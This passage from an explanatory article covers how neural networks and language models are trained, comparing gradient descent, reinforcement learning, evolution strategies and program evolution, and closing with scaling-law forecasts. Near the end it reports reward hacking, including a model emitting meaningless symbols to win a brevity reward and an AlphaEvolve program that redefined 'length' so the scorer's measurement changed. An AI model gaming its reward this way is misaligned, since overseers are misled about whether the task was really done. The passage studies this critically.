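The two weights from the second input stay the same, because that input is 0. With the new values, A outputs 0.629 and B outputs 0.384. The output unit's total is 0.199, so the network now outputs 0.550, and the loss on this example has fallen from 0.125 to 0.101.

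The network has not yet learned anything about exclusive-or. It originally output 0.500 for all four possible inputs, and it now outputs 0.547 for (0, 1), 0.548 for (0, 0) and 0.549 for (1, 1). Most of the change came from the output bias, which affects every output. The total loss over the four examples has risen from 0.500 to 0.505. The network can learn the rule only when the changes that different examples make to the bias cancel out, leaving the changes that distinguish the examples.

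### The main choices and how they go wrong

A network's architecture is the number of layers and units and how they connect. If the network is too small, the loss levels off at a poor value. Wolfram found that the smallest network that could reproduce his chosen function had roughly 100 parameters. Extra units can also speed up learning. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, found that networks learned exclusive-or after an average of about 245 presentations with two hidden units and about 120 with 32.

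The starting weights must differ from one another. If they are all equal, every hidden unit connected to the output receives the same error signal, so the units change identically and remain copies of each other. The loss then stalls however long training continues. Small random starting weights prevent this.

A training run can also stall at a local minimum, the equivalent of a local peak on a fitness landscape. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times and saw this only twice. The stuck network answered (0, 0) and (1, 0) correctly but gave 0.5 for the other two inputs. After 6,587 presentations of each example, further training only made its weights larger. A learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.25 let it escape. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) reported poor local minima only in networks with barely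 enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections created paths around them.

A learning rate that is too high causes divergence, in which the loss grows instead of falling. Suppose the loss is w², for a single weight w. Its slope is 2w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − 2 × the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, w shrinks by a fifth each time. At a rate of 1.1, w goes from 1 to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, crossing the minimum and landing further from it each time. In Chauvin's tests with eight hidden units, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average number of presentations needed from 450 to 68, and higher rates made training unstable.

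In a network with sigmoid outputs, the squared error is bounded, but steps that are too large push units close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid's slope is almost zero and learning nearly stops. This probably explains why the digit reader did no better than guessing at a learning rate of 100.

Programmers also choose the batch size, the number of examples used for each adjustment. With batches of ten, the digit reader made 5,000 adjustments in each pass. Small batches make the loss curve jagged, since a step that helps one example may hurt others, as in the exclusive-or step above. Large batches give steadier steps but fewer of them for the same computing time. Training with large batches can also start slowly. If the exclusive-or network combined all four examples before its first adjustment, their effects would almost cancel out, and no weight or bias would change by more than 0.002.

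The choice of loss affects how strongly the network responds to its mistakes. Suppose a sigmoid output is 0.01 when the target is 1. With half squared error, the error signal is the error, 0.99, times the sigmoid's slope, 0.01 × 0.99. This comes to about 0.01, less than a tenth of the signal at an output of 0.5, so the network learns slowly when it is confidently wrong. Cross-entropy, a loss based on the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, removes the slope and gives a signal of 0.99.

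The data determine what the network can learn, and the training loss can fall even when there are problems with the data. A network overfits when it learns details of the training examples that don't carry over to other examples. Programmers detect overfitting by setting aside some examples and measuring the loss on them during training. If that loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, they can stop training early, add data or use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

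Some mistakes are hard to see in either curve, and a run can finish with a reasonable result without having used the settings its maker chose. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two language models that one researcher built from scratch. The optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes) that the researcher had configured never ran, and a different one trained the attention parts of the models on all 805 billion tokens of the first stage. The larger model still placed seventh of the 17 in its comparison set.

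### How hidden units come to respond to useful patterns

If a hidden unit happens to respond a little more strongly to a pattern that helps with the task, training tends to strengthen that response, because this reduces the error. Other units start from different random weights and may specialise in other patterns. Researchers call these patterns features, and the programmer doesn't have to name them or even know that they exist.

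A simple visual example is a row of six black or white pixels that the network must classify as symmetrical or not. No single pixel says anything about symmetry. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units on all 64 possible rows, and it solved the problem after 1,425 passes. One hidden unit had these weights, from left to right:

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

In one hidden unit, each weight on the left has a weight of equal size and opposite sign in the mirror position on the right, so a symmetrical row adds up to zero. The weights are also in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 (ignoring signs), so each of the eight patterns on one side gives a different sum, which only its mirror image can cancel. The other hidden unit has almost the same weights with the signs reversed, so for any asymmetrical row, one of the two units turns on and suppresses the output. Gradient descent found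 this test from the examples, though a programmer might have designed the same one.

Networks trained on photographs work with far more pixels, and their first layers commonly develop units that respond to edges at particular angles. Joel Dudley of the Icahn School of Medicine told Scientific American that developers can supply millions of cat pictures and let the network learn what a cat looks like.

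Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated a person's nationality or generation. The information about each person passed through a layer of only six units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six mainly distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

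These features are useful because many of the facts depend on them. A person's father, for example, is always one generation older. The network also gave correct answers for the four facts left out of training. Four facts make a small test, but storing each training fact separately would not have produced those answers.

Wolfram takes a different view of what training usually produces. He argues that it typically finds some complicated computation that happens to give the right results, without any mechanism that people could recognise. The family network is weak evidence against him, since Rumelhart and colleagues chose a problem with a neat structure and used weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret. Large language models give some support to both sides. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have identified procedures in them for retrieving relevant words from earlier in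 a sentence, but also that a model may use different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary. (How researchers find such procedures is a separate subject.)

### Training a language model to predict text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, a type of network whose attention layers let each position in the text draw on information from earlier positions. The network calculates how much to draw from each one using both the text and the weights.

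The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 0.25, the loss is 1.39. A model that gave equal probability to each of 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8. Backpropagation then works as it did for exclusive-or. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes these choices for a very large model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger of its two versions has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters. Most of the parameters belong to "experts", blocks of units that specialise during training. For each token, a small routing network usually picks six of the 384 experts in a layer, and one more expert is always active, so the model uses only 49 billion parameters for each token.

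DeepSeek trained this version on 33 trillion tokens. The learning rate rose to 0.0002 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for most of the run, and fell to 0.00002 near the end. The batch size grew to 94.4 million tokens, which implies at least 350,000 adjustments. That is fairly close to the 150,000 adjustments in the digit reader's thirty passes, but each of DeepSeek's used vastly more data and changed far more weights.

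The run also went wrong visibly, with repeated jumps in the loss. Going back to an earlier saved copy helped only for a while. DeepSeek's engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. They found two remedies. After a jump, the program temporarily chose experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. Throughout training, it also limited certain values inside the experts, some of them to between −10 and 10. *DeepSeek-V4* says that there is still no full theoretical explanation of why these remedies work. For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 45 trillion tokens of training with no instability.

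People also decide what text the model sees. DeepSeek filtered out automatically generated and templated web pages and made a particular effort to collect long documents such as scientific papers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion, partly by favouring rare and high-quality material. Outsiders can seldom examine such decisions in full. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), most models with public weights are released without complete information about their training data and methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an exception, with the data, code and intermediate versions public for every stage.

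### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model trained only to predict text may follow a question with more questions, because some documents do. Developers therefore train it further. The stages vary in number and order, but a common sequence is as follows.

| Stage | Material | What training makes more likely | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | Web pages, code, papers and other documents | The token that actually came next | Text, architecture, learning rate and batch size |
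| Fine-tuning on examples | Prompts with answers to imitate | The answer in the example | Prompts, answers and length of training |
| Preference tuning | Answers ranked against each other | Answers like those ranked higher | Who ranks them and by what instructions |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Prompts and the model's own answers | Answers that pass the check | Tasks, checking program and rules for awarding points |

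Fine-tuning on examples still uses next-token prediction, but usually counts only the tokens in the answer. Developers also tend to use smaller steps in later stages so that new training does not undo too much of the old. The experiments in *SPT* (2026), on a model with 360 million parameters, used a learning rate of 0.00002 for fine-tuning on examples and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning.

For preference tuning, people compare answers to the same prompt. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, developers can use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting each change so that the language model doesn't lose its ability to use language. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation,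 skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

A program can often check a language model's answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model produces its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so nobody needs to write example solutions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that examples teach a model form, preferences teach it taste, and checked answers teach it judgment. "Judgment" is a generous description, since the check may cover only the final answer.

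DeepSeek's version of this method compares several attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers and three are correct, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.375. In the simplest form of the calculation, each answer's signal is its score minus that average, which gives +0.625 for a correct answer and −0.375 for a wrong one. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

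Developers need tasks of the right difficulty. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3 dropped prompts the model already answered correctly too often. A reward that stays at zero may mean the tasks are too hard, or that the checking program can't find the answer in the model's output. Awarding partial credit can help, as it does in a genetic algorithm.

The model's attempts must also vary. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If entropy collapses, the attempts become nearly identical and there is little left to compare. This happened at step 30 in one of Verma's runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports the same problem in applying its mathematics training to the smallest model in the series, and alternates mathematics with programming in response.

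Many tasks, such as writing a good summary, have no simple check. For these, DeepSeek had the language model itself judge the answers against written criteria, and also trained it to judge better. People still supplied the criteria and some annotations, but the score depended partly on weights set by training. In earlier stages, the scoring rule came entirely from people or a fixed formula, except where a reward model was used.

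DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming before combining them. In the last stage, a single model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists gave to each next token. People set how much each specialist counted, usually according to its importance.

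## Choosing between evolution and gradient descent, or combining them

Gradient descent is usually the better choice when a program can compute how the objective changes with each weight. For the digit reader, one backward pass computes this for all 23,860 weights and biases. Estimating it by changing them one at a time would take 23,861 tests, including one of the unchanged network. Evolution needs only scores, so it also works where there is no slope to compute. Thompson's chip was such a case, because each configuration bit is either 0 or 1, with no values in between. Computer programs are another, since changing one character may stop a program from running.

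Some neural networks have no usable slope either. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that calculated entirely in small whole numbers. With a population of 1,048,576, their evolution strategy reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width that they trained by plain gradient descent. Evolution needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Developers rarely train transformers with plain gradient descent, so the comparison probably makes evolution look better than it would against standard training methods.

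Gradient descent can work even when the score has no slope. Reinforcement learning, for example, can train a language model on answers marked only "correct" or "incorrect", because it needs slopes only for the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. Developers can therefore fine-tune a language model with either evolution or gradient descent, and have to compare accuracy, computing costs and side effects.

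### Evolving a network's structure

Gradient descent leaves a network's units and connections as people set them. Adding a unit is an all-or-nothing change, which suits evolution better. In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a genetic algorithm that evolves the structure and the weights together. Its genome is a list of connections. Each entry names the two units that the connection joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an identifying number. A run goes as follows:

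1. The population starts with very small networks, whose inputs connect directly to their outputs.
2. Each network attempts the task and receives a score.
3. Mutation changes weights, adds a connection between two existing units, or splits a connection by putting a new unit in the middle. After a split, the connection into the new unit has a weight of 1 and the one leading out keeps the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.
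4. Crossover uses the identifying numbers to match the parents' connections. Each number shows when a connection first appeared in the run, so the program can match connections even when the parents have different structures.
5. The program groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species. A new structure usually scores badly until its weights have adjusted, and this gives it time to do so.

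NEAT's starting networks can't solve exclusive-or, because they have no hidden units, so a successful run has to add at least one. Programmers don't choose how many hidden units to add, but they still choose the score and the rules by which networks grow. They can also use evolution to choose a network's structure and gradient descent to train its weights.

### Evolution strategies, term by term

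An evolution strategy usually keeps the structure fixed and searches for weights. It has no crossover. The version that researchers now apply to language models repeats one update:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here θ is the list of all the network's weights. The program makes N perturbed copies of the network. For copy *i*, it draws εᵢ, a list of random numbers as long as θ, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies εᵢ by a small noise scale σ, adds the result to the weights and scores the copy. Zᵢ is the copy's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The program multiplies each εᵢ by its Zᵢ, averages these products over the N copies and multiplies the average by the learning rate α. The resulting update moves the weights towards the perturbations of copies that scored above average and away from those of copies that scored below it.

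Suppose a network has only two weights, A and B, and its score is the number of correct answers out of ten. The score depends on A, while B has no effect at all. With N = 4, σ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, one step might look like this:

| Copy | ε for A | ε for B | Correct answers | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7 | 1.26 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 3 | −1.26 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 6 | 0.63 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 4 | −0.63 |

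For A, the four products of Z and ε average 0.79, so A rises by 0.079. For B, they average 0.17, so B rises by 0.017, only because the copies with good scores happened to have higher values of B. The next step may move B back or further away. More copies would make these accidental changes smaller, but the program would have to score each one.

This update has more in common with gradient descent than with a genetic algorithm, although *evolution strategy* and *genetic algorithm* sound like near-synonyms. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, the update is meant to maximise the average score of the perturbed copies around θ. That average changes smoothly with the weights even if the score itself jumps, so it has a slope, which the update estimates. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of objectives, the expected update approaches the slope of the score itself as the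 number of parameters *d* grows, as long as the noise scale shrinks faster than 1/√d.

Evolution strategies are also easy to spread over many computers. The machines exchange only seeds and scores, not billions of weight changes, because each machine can recreate a perturbation exactly from its seed. The method also needs no backward pass, which saves memory. Sarkar and colleagues made it more efficient still by building each perturbation from much smaller lists of numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the simplest version draws 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

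*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) combines evolution and gradients in one training loop. Perturbed copies of a language model answer the same prompt, and answers that agree with the majority earn a reward, so nobody has to supply the correct one. A gradient step then makes the rewarded answers more likely in the main model. The perturbations provide variety, which ordinary reinforcement learning gets by sampling different tokens from a single model. Because the majority may be wrong, the method can reinforce wrong answers.

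### Tuning billions of weights with 30 copies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan, Miikkulainen and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to tune every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies of the model per step. Many researchers had assumed that evolution strategies could not search billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues report that earlier studies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters, though Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in one of those studies at 1,440.

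Their main test was Countdown, an arithmetic task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 49 − (73 − 41) = 17. They trained on 200 problems and tested on 2,000 others. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 10.0% to 60.5%. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, the best reinforcement learning result for this model was 32.5%.

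The revised version of February 2026 added stronger baselines, the best of which reached 43.8%. Evolution strategies still came first on all seven models, though sometimes narrowly. On the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, they scored 14.4%. Two implementations of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same prompt, scored 0.5% and 13.0% on that model. Much of the original gap therefore came from how well the reinforcement learning had been set up. Qiu and colleagues have a point about the convenience of evolution, since they used the same settings for it on every Countdown model, while GRPO needed a separate search for settings on each one.

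Other groups have since made their own comparisons. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution and a different implementation of GRPO. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested a newer model on four tasks. The table gives the Countdown results.

| Study | Model | Evolution strategy | Best reinforcement learning result |
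|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.5% | 43.8% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 31.0% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7 1.5B | 35% | 23% |

The two results for Llama-3.2-1B are the most informative. Evolution scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO did more than twice as well for Abdi and colleagues as for Qiu and colleagues. Abdi and colleagues write that evolution came within three or four percentage points of GRPO on both their models, which is clearly wrong for this one. GRPO did better in seven of their eight comparisons. The studies also measured accuracy somewhat differently, since Abdi and colleagues report the highest score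 during training and Qiu and colleagues report the score after a fixed number of steps.

Evolution did better in the other two studies. Hoy and colleagues found it ahead on three of four tasks after 100 steps and on all four after 300. Sarkar and colleagues gave both methods the same hardware and time, but evolution could run 1,024 attempts in parallel on one processor and GRPO only 64, so evolution's advantage there came partly from using less memory. On standard mathematics tests, Qiu and colleagues claim only that evolution is competitive. Three versions of their evolved model scored between 76.6% and 80.6% on a set of 500 problems, and three models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 78.0% and 80.6%.

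Evolution strategies can clearly fine-tune large models, but the claim that they are generally more accurate has not held up. It is unclear why 30 copies are enough, though Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few of the billions of directions available. If so, it helps to start from a model that has already learned a great deal. Sarkar and colleagues needed large populations to train their whole-number model from random weights, and a population of two did much worse.

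### Random drift and forgetting

The accidental change to weight B in the example above becomes a real problem in a network with billions of weights. Most of them matter little to any one task, so an evolution strategy moves them more or less at random. Hoy and colleagues worked out how far this should take the whole network:

(total distance)² ≈ α² · d · T / N

where *d* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of steps. They used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with about 4 billion parameters. The formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. Someone could have forecast the size of the change before the run almost exactly, without being able to say which way any particular weight would go.

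GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0 after the first task and 1.84 after the fourth. It left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged, while evolution left 2% to 4%. Even so, when Hoy and colleagues blended the two final models' weights in different proportions, the mixtures performed about as well as the originals. This fits the idea that most of evolution's movement of the weights has no effect on the trained tasks.

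Training a model with evolution can affect its other abilities, however. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With evolution, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in a row. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution and rose to 78.3% with GRPO, while scores on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

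GRPO therefore looks safer for a model that has to keep its other abilities. Developers who use an evolution strategy should stop as soon as the new task stops improving, because further steps add drift without benefit. Judging by the formula, a larger population or a lower learning rate would also reduce drift, but a larger population needs more computing and a lower learning rate slows progress.

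### Evolving programs with a language model

A search can also evolve the text of a program. Random changes to code nearly always break it, so AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a language model propose them. FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company, worked in a similar way. The general procedure is as follows:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates.
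2. The system selects one or more good programs from those it has stored and puts them in a prompt.
3. The language model writes a changed version.
4. The system runs this version and scores it.
5. Promising versions join the store, and the cycle repeats.

The language model replaces random mutation, and the system can also get something like crossover by showing the model several programs at once. The model's weights needn't change during the search. Gradient descent has already trained the model to write plausible code, and evolution uses scores to select the suggestions that work. The method suits problems where a computer can score a program quickly and reliably, such as finding a mathematical construction or a faster algorithm.

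Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, in 2025, and other researchers have built variants. Comparing these systems fairly is difficult because one may use far more text per candidate than another. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) proposes comparing them by the number of tokens they use. Counting candidates, as in the Royal Road experiments, would miss most of this difference.

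### What a person can read afterwards

An evolved program is ordinary source code. A programmer can read it, test its parts separately, compare it with the previous version and remove a line that looks wrong. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, one user reported that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." The score went up because the program had changed what the scoring code was measuring. Anyone who read the program could see this, but the same trick would be much harder to find in a neural network's weights.

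Even when code is readable, a long program may work for reasons that its text doesn't make obvious, and reading it won't explain why the language model proposed a particular line. But a person can at least check what the program does without understanding the model that wrote it.

| Method | What the search needs | What it produces | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | A slope for every weight | Weights | Numbers |
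| NEAT | A score | Structure and weights | A wiring diagram, if the network is small |
| Evolution strategy | A score | Weights | Numbers |
| Program evolution | A score | Source code | The program and each change to it |

Comparing the weights before and after training reveals little if an evolution strategy made the changes. Qiu and colleagues found that, in most of their models, the sizes of the changes looked almost the same as those of a random walk, although accuracy had risen sharply. The useful changes may still be concentrated in a few places. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) also used an evolution strategy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, and traced most of the improvement to the small share of weights that had changed most. They did not know what those weights computed.

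### Do evolution strategies hack rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are inherently less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from training a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward that depended on brevity and not directly on whether the answer was right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced a few meaningless symbols instead of words when there was little or no penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. A stronger penalty eliminated the problem. Evolution reached similar rewards without any penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking.

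They attribute this to how an evolution strategy scores many perturbed models together. If a trick works only with very particular weights, most of the perturbed models will fail at it and their average score will be low. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, may sample one successful trick and then make it more likely. The explanation is plausible for fragile tricks, but averaging does not protect against a trick that still works after small changes to the weights.

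Park and colleagues describe a trick of this sort. Three of the four researchers also worked on *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. To train a language model to judge whether it knew an answer, they asked it a question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. If the reward depended only on whether the self-assessment was correct, a model could score perfectly by answering everything wrongly and always claiming ignorance. They write that such a reward "invites reward hacking", even though they were using an evolution strategy. They therefore gave two points when both the answer and the self-assessment were correct, one point when only one was, and none otherwise. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model claimed to know an answer, it was wrong 54% of the time before training with this reward and 30% afterwards.

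Evolving programs doesn't generally protect against reward hacking either. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls it a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. Before each run, a language model reviewed the user's scoring program for known loopholes and caught many common ones, but hacks still often appeared during the search. This is only indirect evidence about evolution strategies, since AlphaEvolve doesn't average scores over many similar candidates as they do.

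Qiu and colleagues suggest that models tuned by evolution are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails, but the results on forgetting make this doubtful. In the experiment on short answers, evolution changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did for a similar reward, and Hoy and colleagues saw the same on Countdown. However, when they went on to train on mathematics, evolution shifted the model's outputs on chemistry questions by a KL divergence of 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO. Guardrails also lie outside the trained task, so such drift might damage them too.

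The direct evidence for less reward hacking comes from one model and one simple reward, with two training prompts, eight test prompts and four runs per setting. Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues compared accuracy and forgetting, so their results don't settle whether one method leads to less reward hacking. A better test would train models with both methods on the same set of rewards with known loopholes, including some loopholes that still work after small changes to the weights.

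## Predicting the outcome of a training run

Developers of a large model can usually afford only one full training run, so they try to forecast its result from smaller runs. Loss is the easiest result to forecast. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict, and for some tasks a developer can at best estimate the probability that a run will succeed.

### Scaling laws for loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the size of its training run. Researchers fit it to runs they have already finished. Its basic form is

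L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

C is usually compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, but it can also be the number of parameters or the amount of data. L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as C increases. A language model's loss has this floor because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other term, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss.

Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. If the floor is 1.70 and the reducible loss starts at 1.00, the total loss falls from 2.70 to 2.59. A hundred times the compute lowers it to 2.49, and a thousand times lowers it to 2.41. Halving the reducible loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. The reducible loss forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) nevertheless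 treats the law as a local empirical model, not a theorem, because the slope can differ from one range of sizes to another.

Developers also have to divide their compute between a larger model and more training text. A common formula for this is

L(N, D) = E + P / N^a + Q / D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the floor, and the other four constants come from the fit. More text helps little if the model is too small for its data, because the second term then dominates, and extra parameters help little if there is too little data. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and when it is divided optimally between the two, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). If a and b are both 0.1, the exponent is −0.05, as in the example.

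Researchers have disagreed about how best to divide computation between parameters and data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, which led developers to train early language models too little. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of training.

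### How well forecasts of loss hold up

Researchers test a scaling law by predicting runs left out of the fit. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several laws to runs that used little compute and used them to predict 112 runs that used more. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had an average error 3.9 times as large, and its error reached 3.47% on runs close to the best balance of parameters and data. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data and then trained five larger models. Their losses differed from the predictions by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most.

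These errors are larger than they look because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In the example above, 1% of the starting loss is 0.027, and reducing the loss by that much takes about 1.7 times the compute.

Errors also grow with the difference in scale between the small runs and the run being forecast. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more with every tenfold increase in scale. If the true exponent is 0.045 and the fitted one is 0.05, the forecast of the reducible loss is about 1% too low after a tenfold increase and about 3% too low after a thousandfold one. Uncertainty about the floor adds to the uncertainty of the forecast.

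Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. But when they repeated the fit with different samples of runs, the resulting laws agreed near the data and diverged at larger sizes. The small runs could not determine the floor, which is the loss that remains however large the model gets, so estimates of it varied widely. These estimates can change which of two designs appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through it. "Pre-norm" did better at every size they explored. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, "post-norm" appeared to overtake it eventually, but with a shared floor it did not.

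Badly chosen settings can hide the law altogether. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no law, and with 16 they could not estimate it reliably. The law was clear with 64, but their estimate became accurate only with 256. Small models need this much tuning because few combinations suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Good settings are therefore easier to find for the large run than for the small runs used to forecast it.

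A forecast can also fail because the data change. *InfoLaw* (2026), which studies training on repeated data and mixtures of different quality, found that a traditional scaling law fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters predicted too low a loss for larger models, and so overestimated how well they would perform.

Once a run has started, the early part of its loss curve can also help predict the rest. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5 used a one-layer model's settings and the first 20% of its training curve to forecast eight later values of the loss. The average error was 0.045, compared with 0.58 without the settings and 1.24 for assuming that the loss would stay at its last observed value. All eight values fell inside the forecast's 80% intervals, but this was a single run, and the forecast assumed that nothing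 would interrupt it.

### From loss to scores on tasks

Developers mainly want to know what a model will be able to do. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes a two-step forecast. Researchers first use the model's size and data to predict its loss on the text of the correct answers. They then convert this loss into a score using an S-shaped curve, which is flat near chance and near the best possible score, and steep in between. If every small model scores close to chance, the results reveal little about where the steep part begins.

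Forecasts can work well once small models have begun to succeed at a task. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit, with an average error below 3 percentage points. It fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because results near chance were too noisy. The method is therefore little help in predicting when a model will begin to do a task that smaller models can't do at all.

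Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell.

The pattern also depended on how researchers ran the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a regular trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. On one question-answering task, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better.

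The 39% figure may not hold generally, since it comes from one set of models and one way of fitting them. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better measurement methods might make more tasks predictable. But a developer can't assume a task is predictable without checking.

Comparing two models is easier than forecasting a score. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data with the same loss have similar abilities, even when their architectures differ. A developer could then choose the architecture with the lower loss without knowing what the finished model will be able to do. Research on repeated runs suggests that some abilities can differ even when the loss is the same.

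### Nearly identical starts

All these forecasts treat runs with the same settings as interchangeable, apart from some noise. Such runs may have similar losses but can produce very different networks. Kolen and Pollack studied this in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), using an exclusive-or network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. They trained between 8 and 8,355 networks for each of 114 combinations of two learning rates, three levels of momentum (which carries part of the last weight change over into the next) and 19 ranges for the random starting weights.

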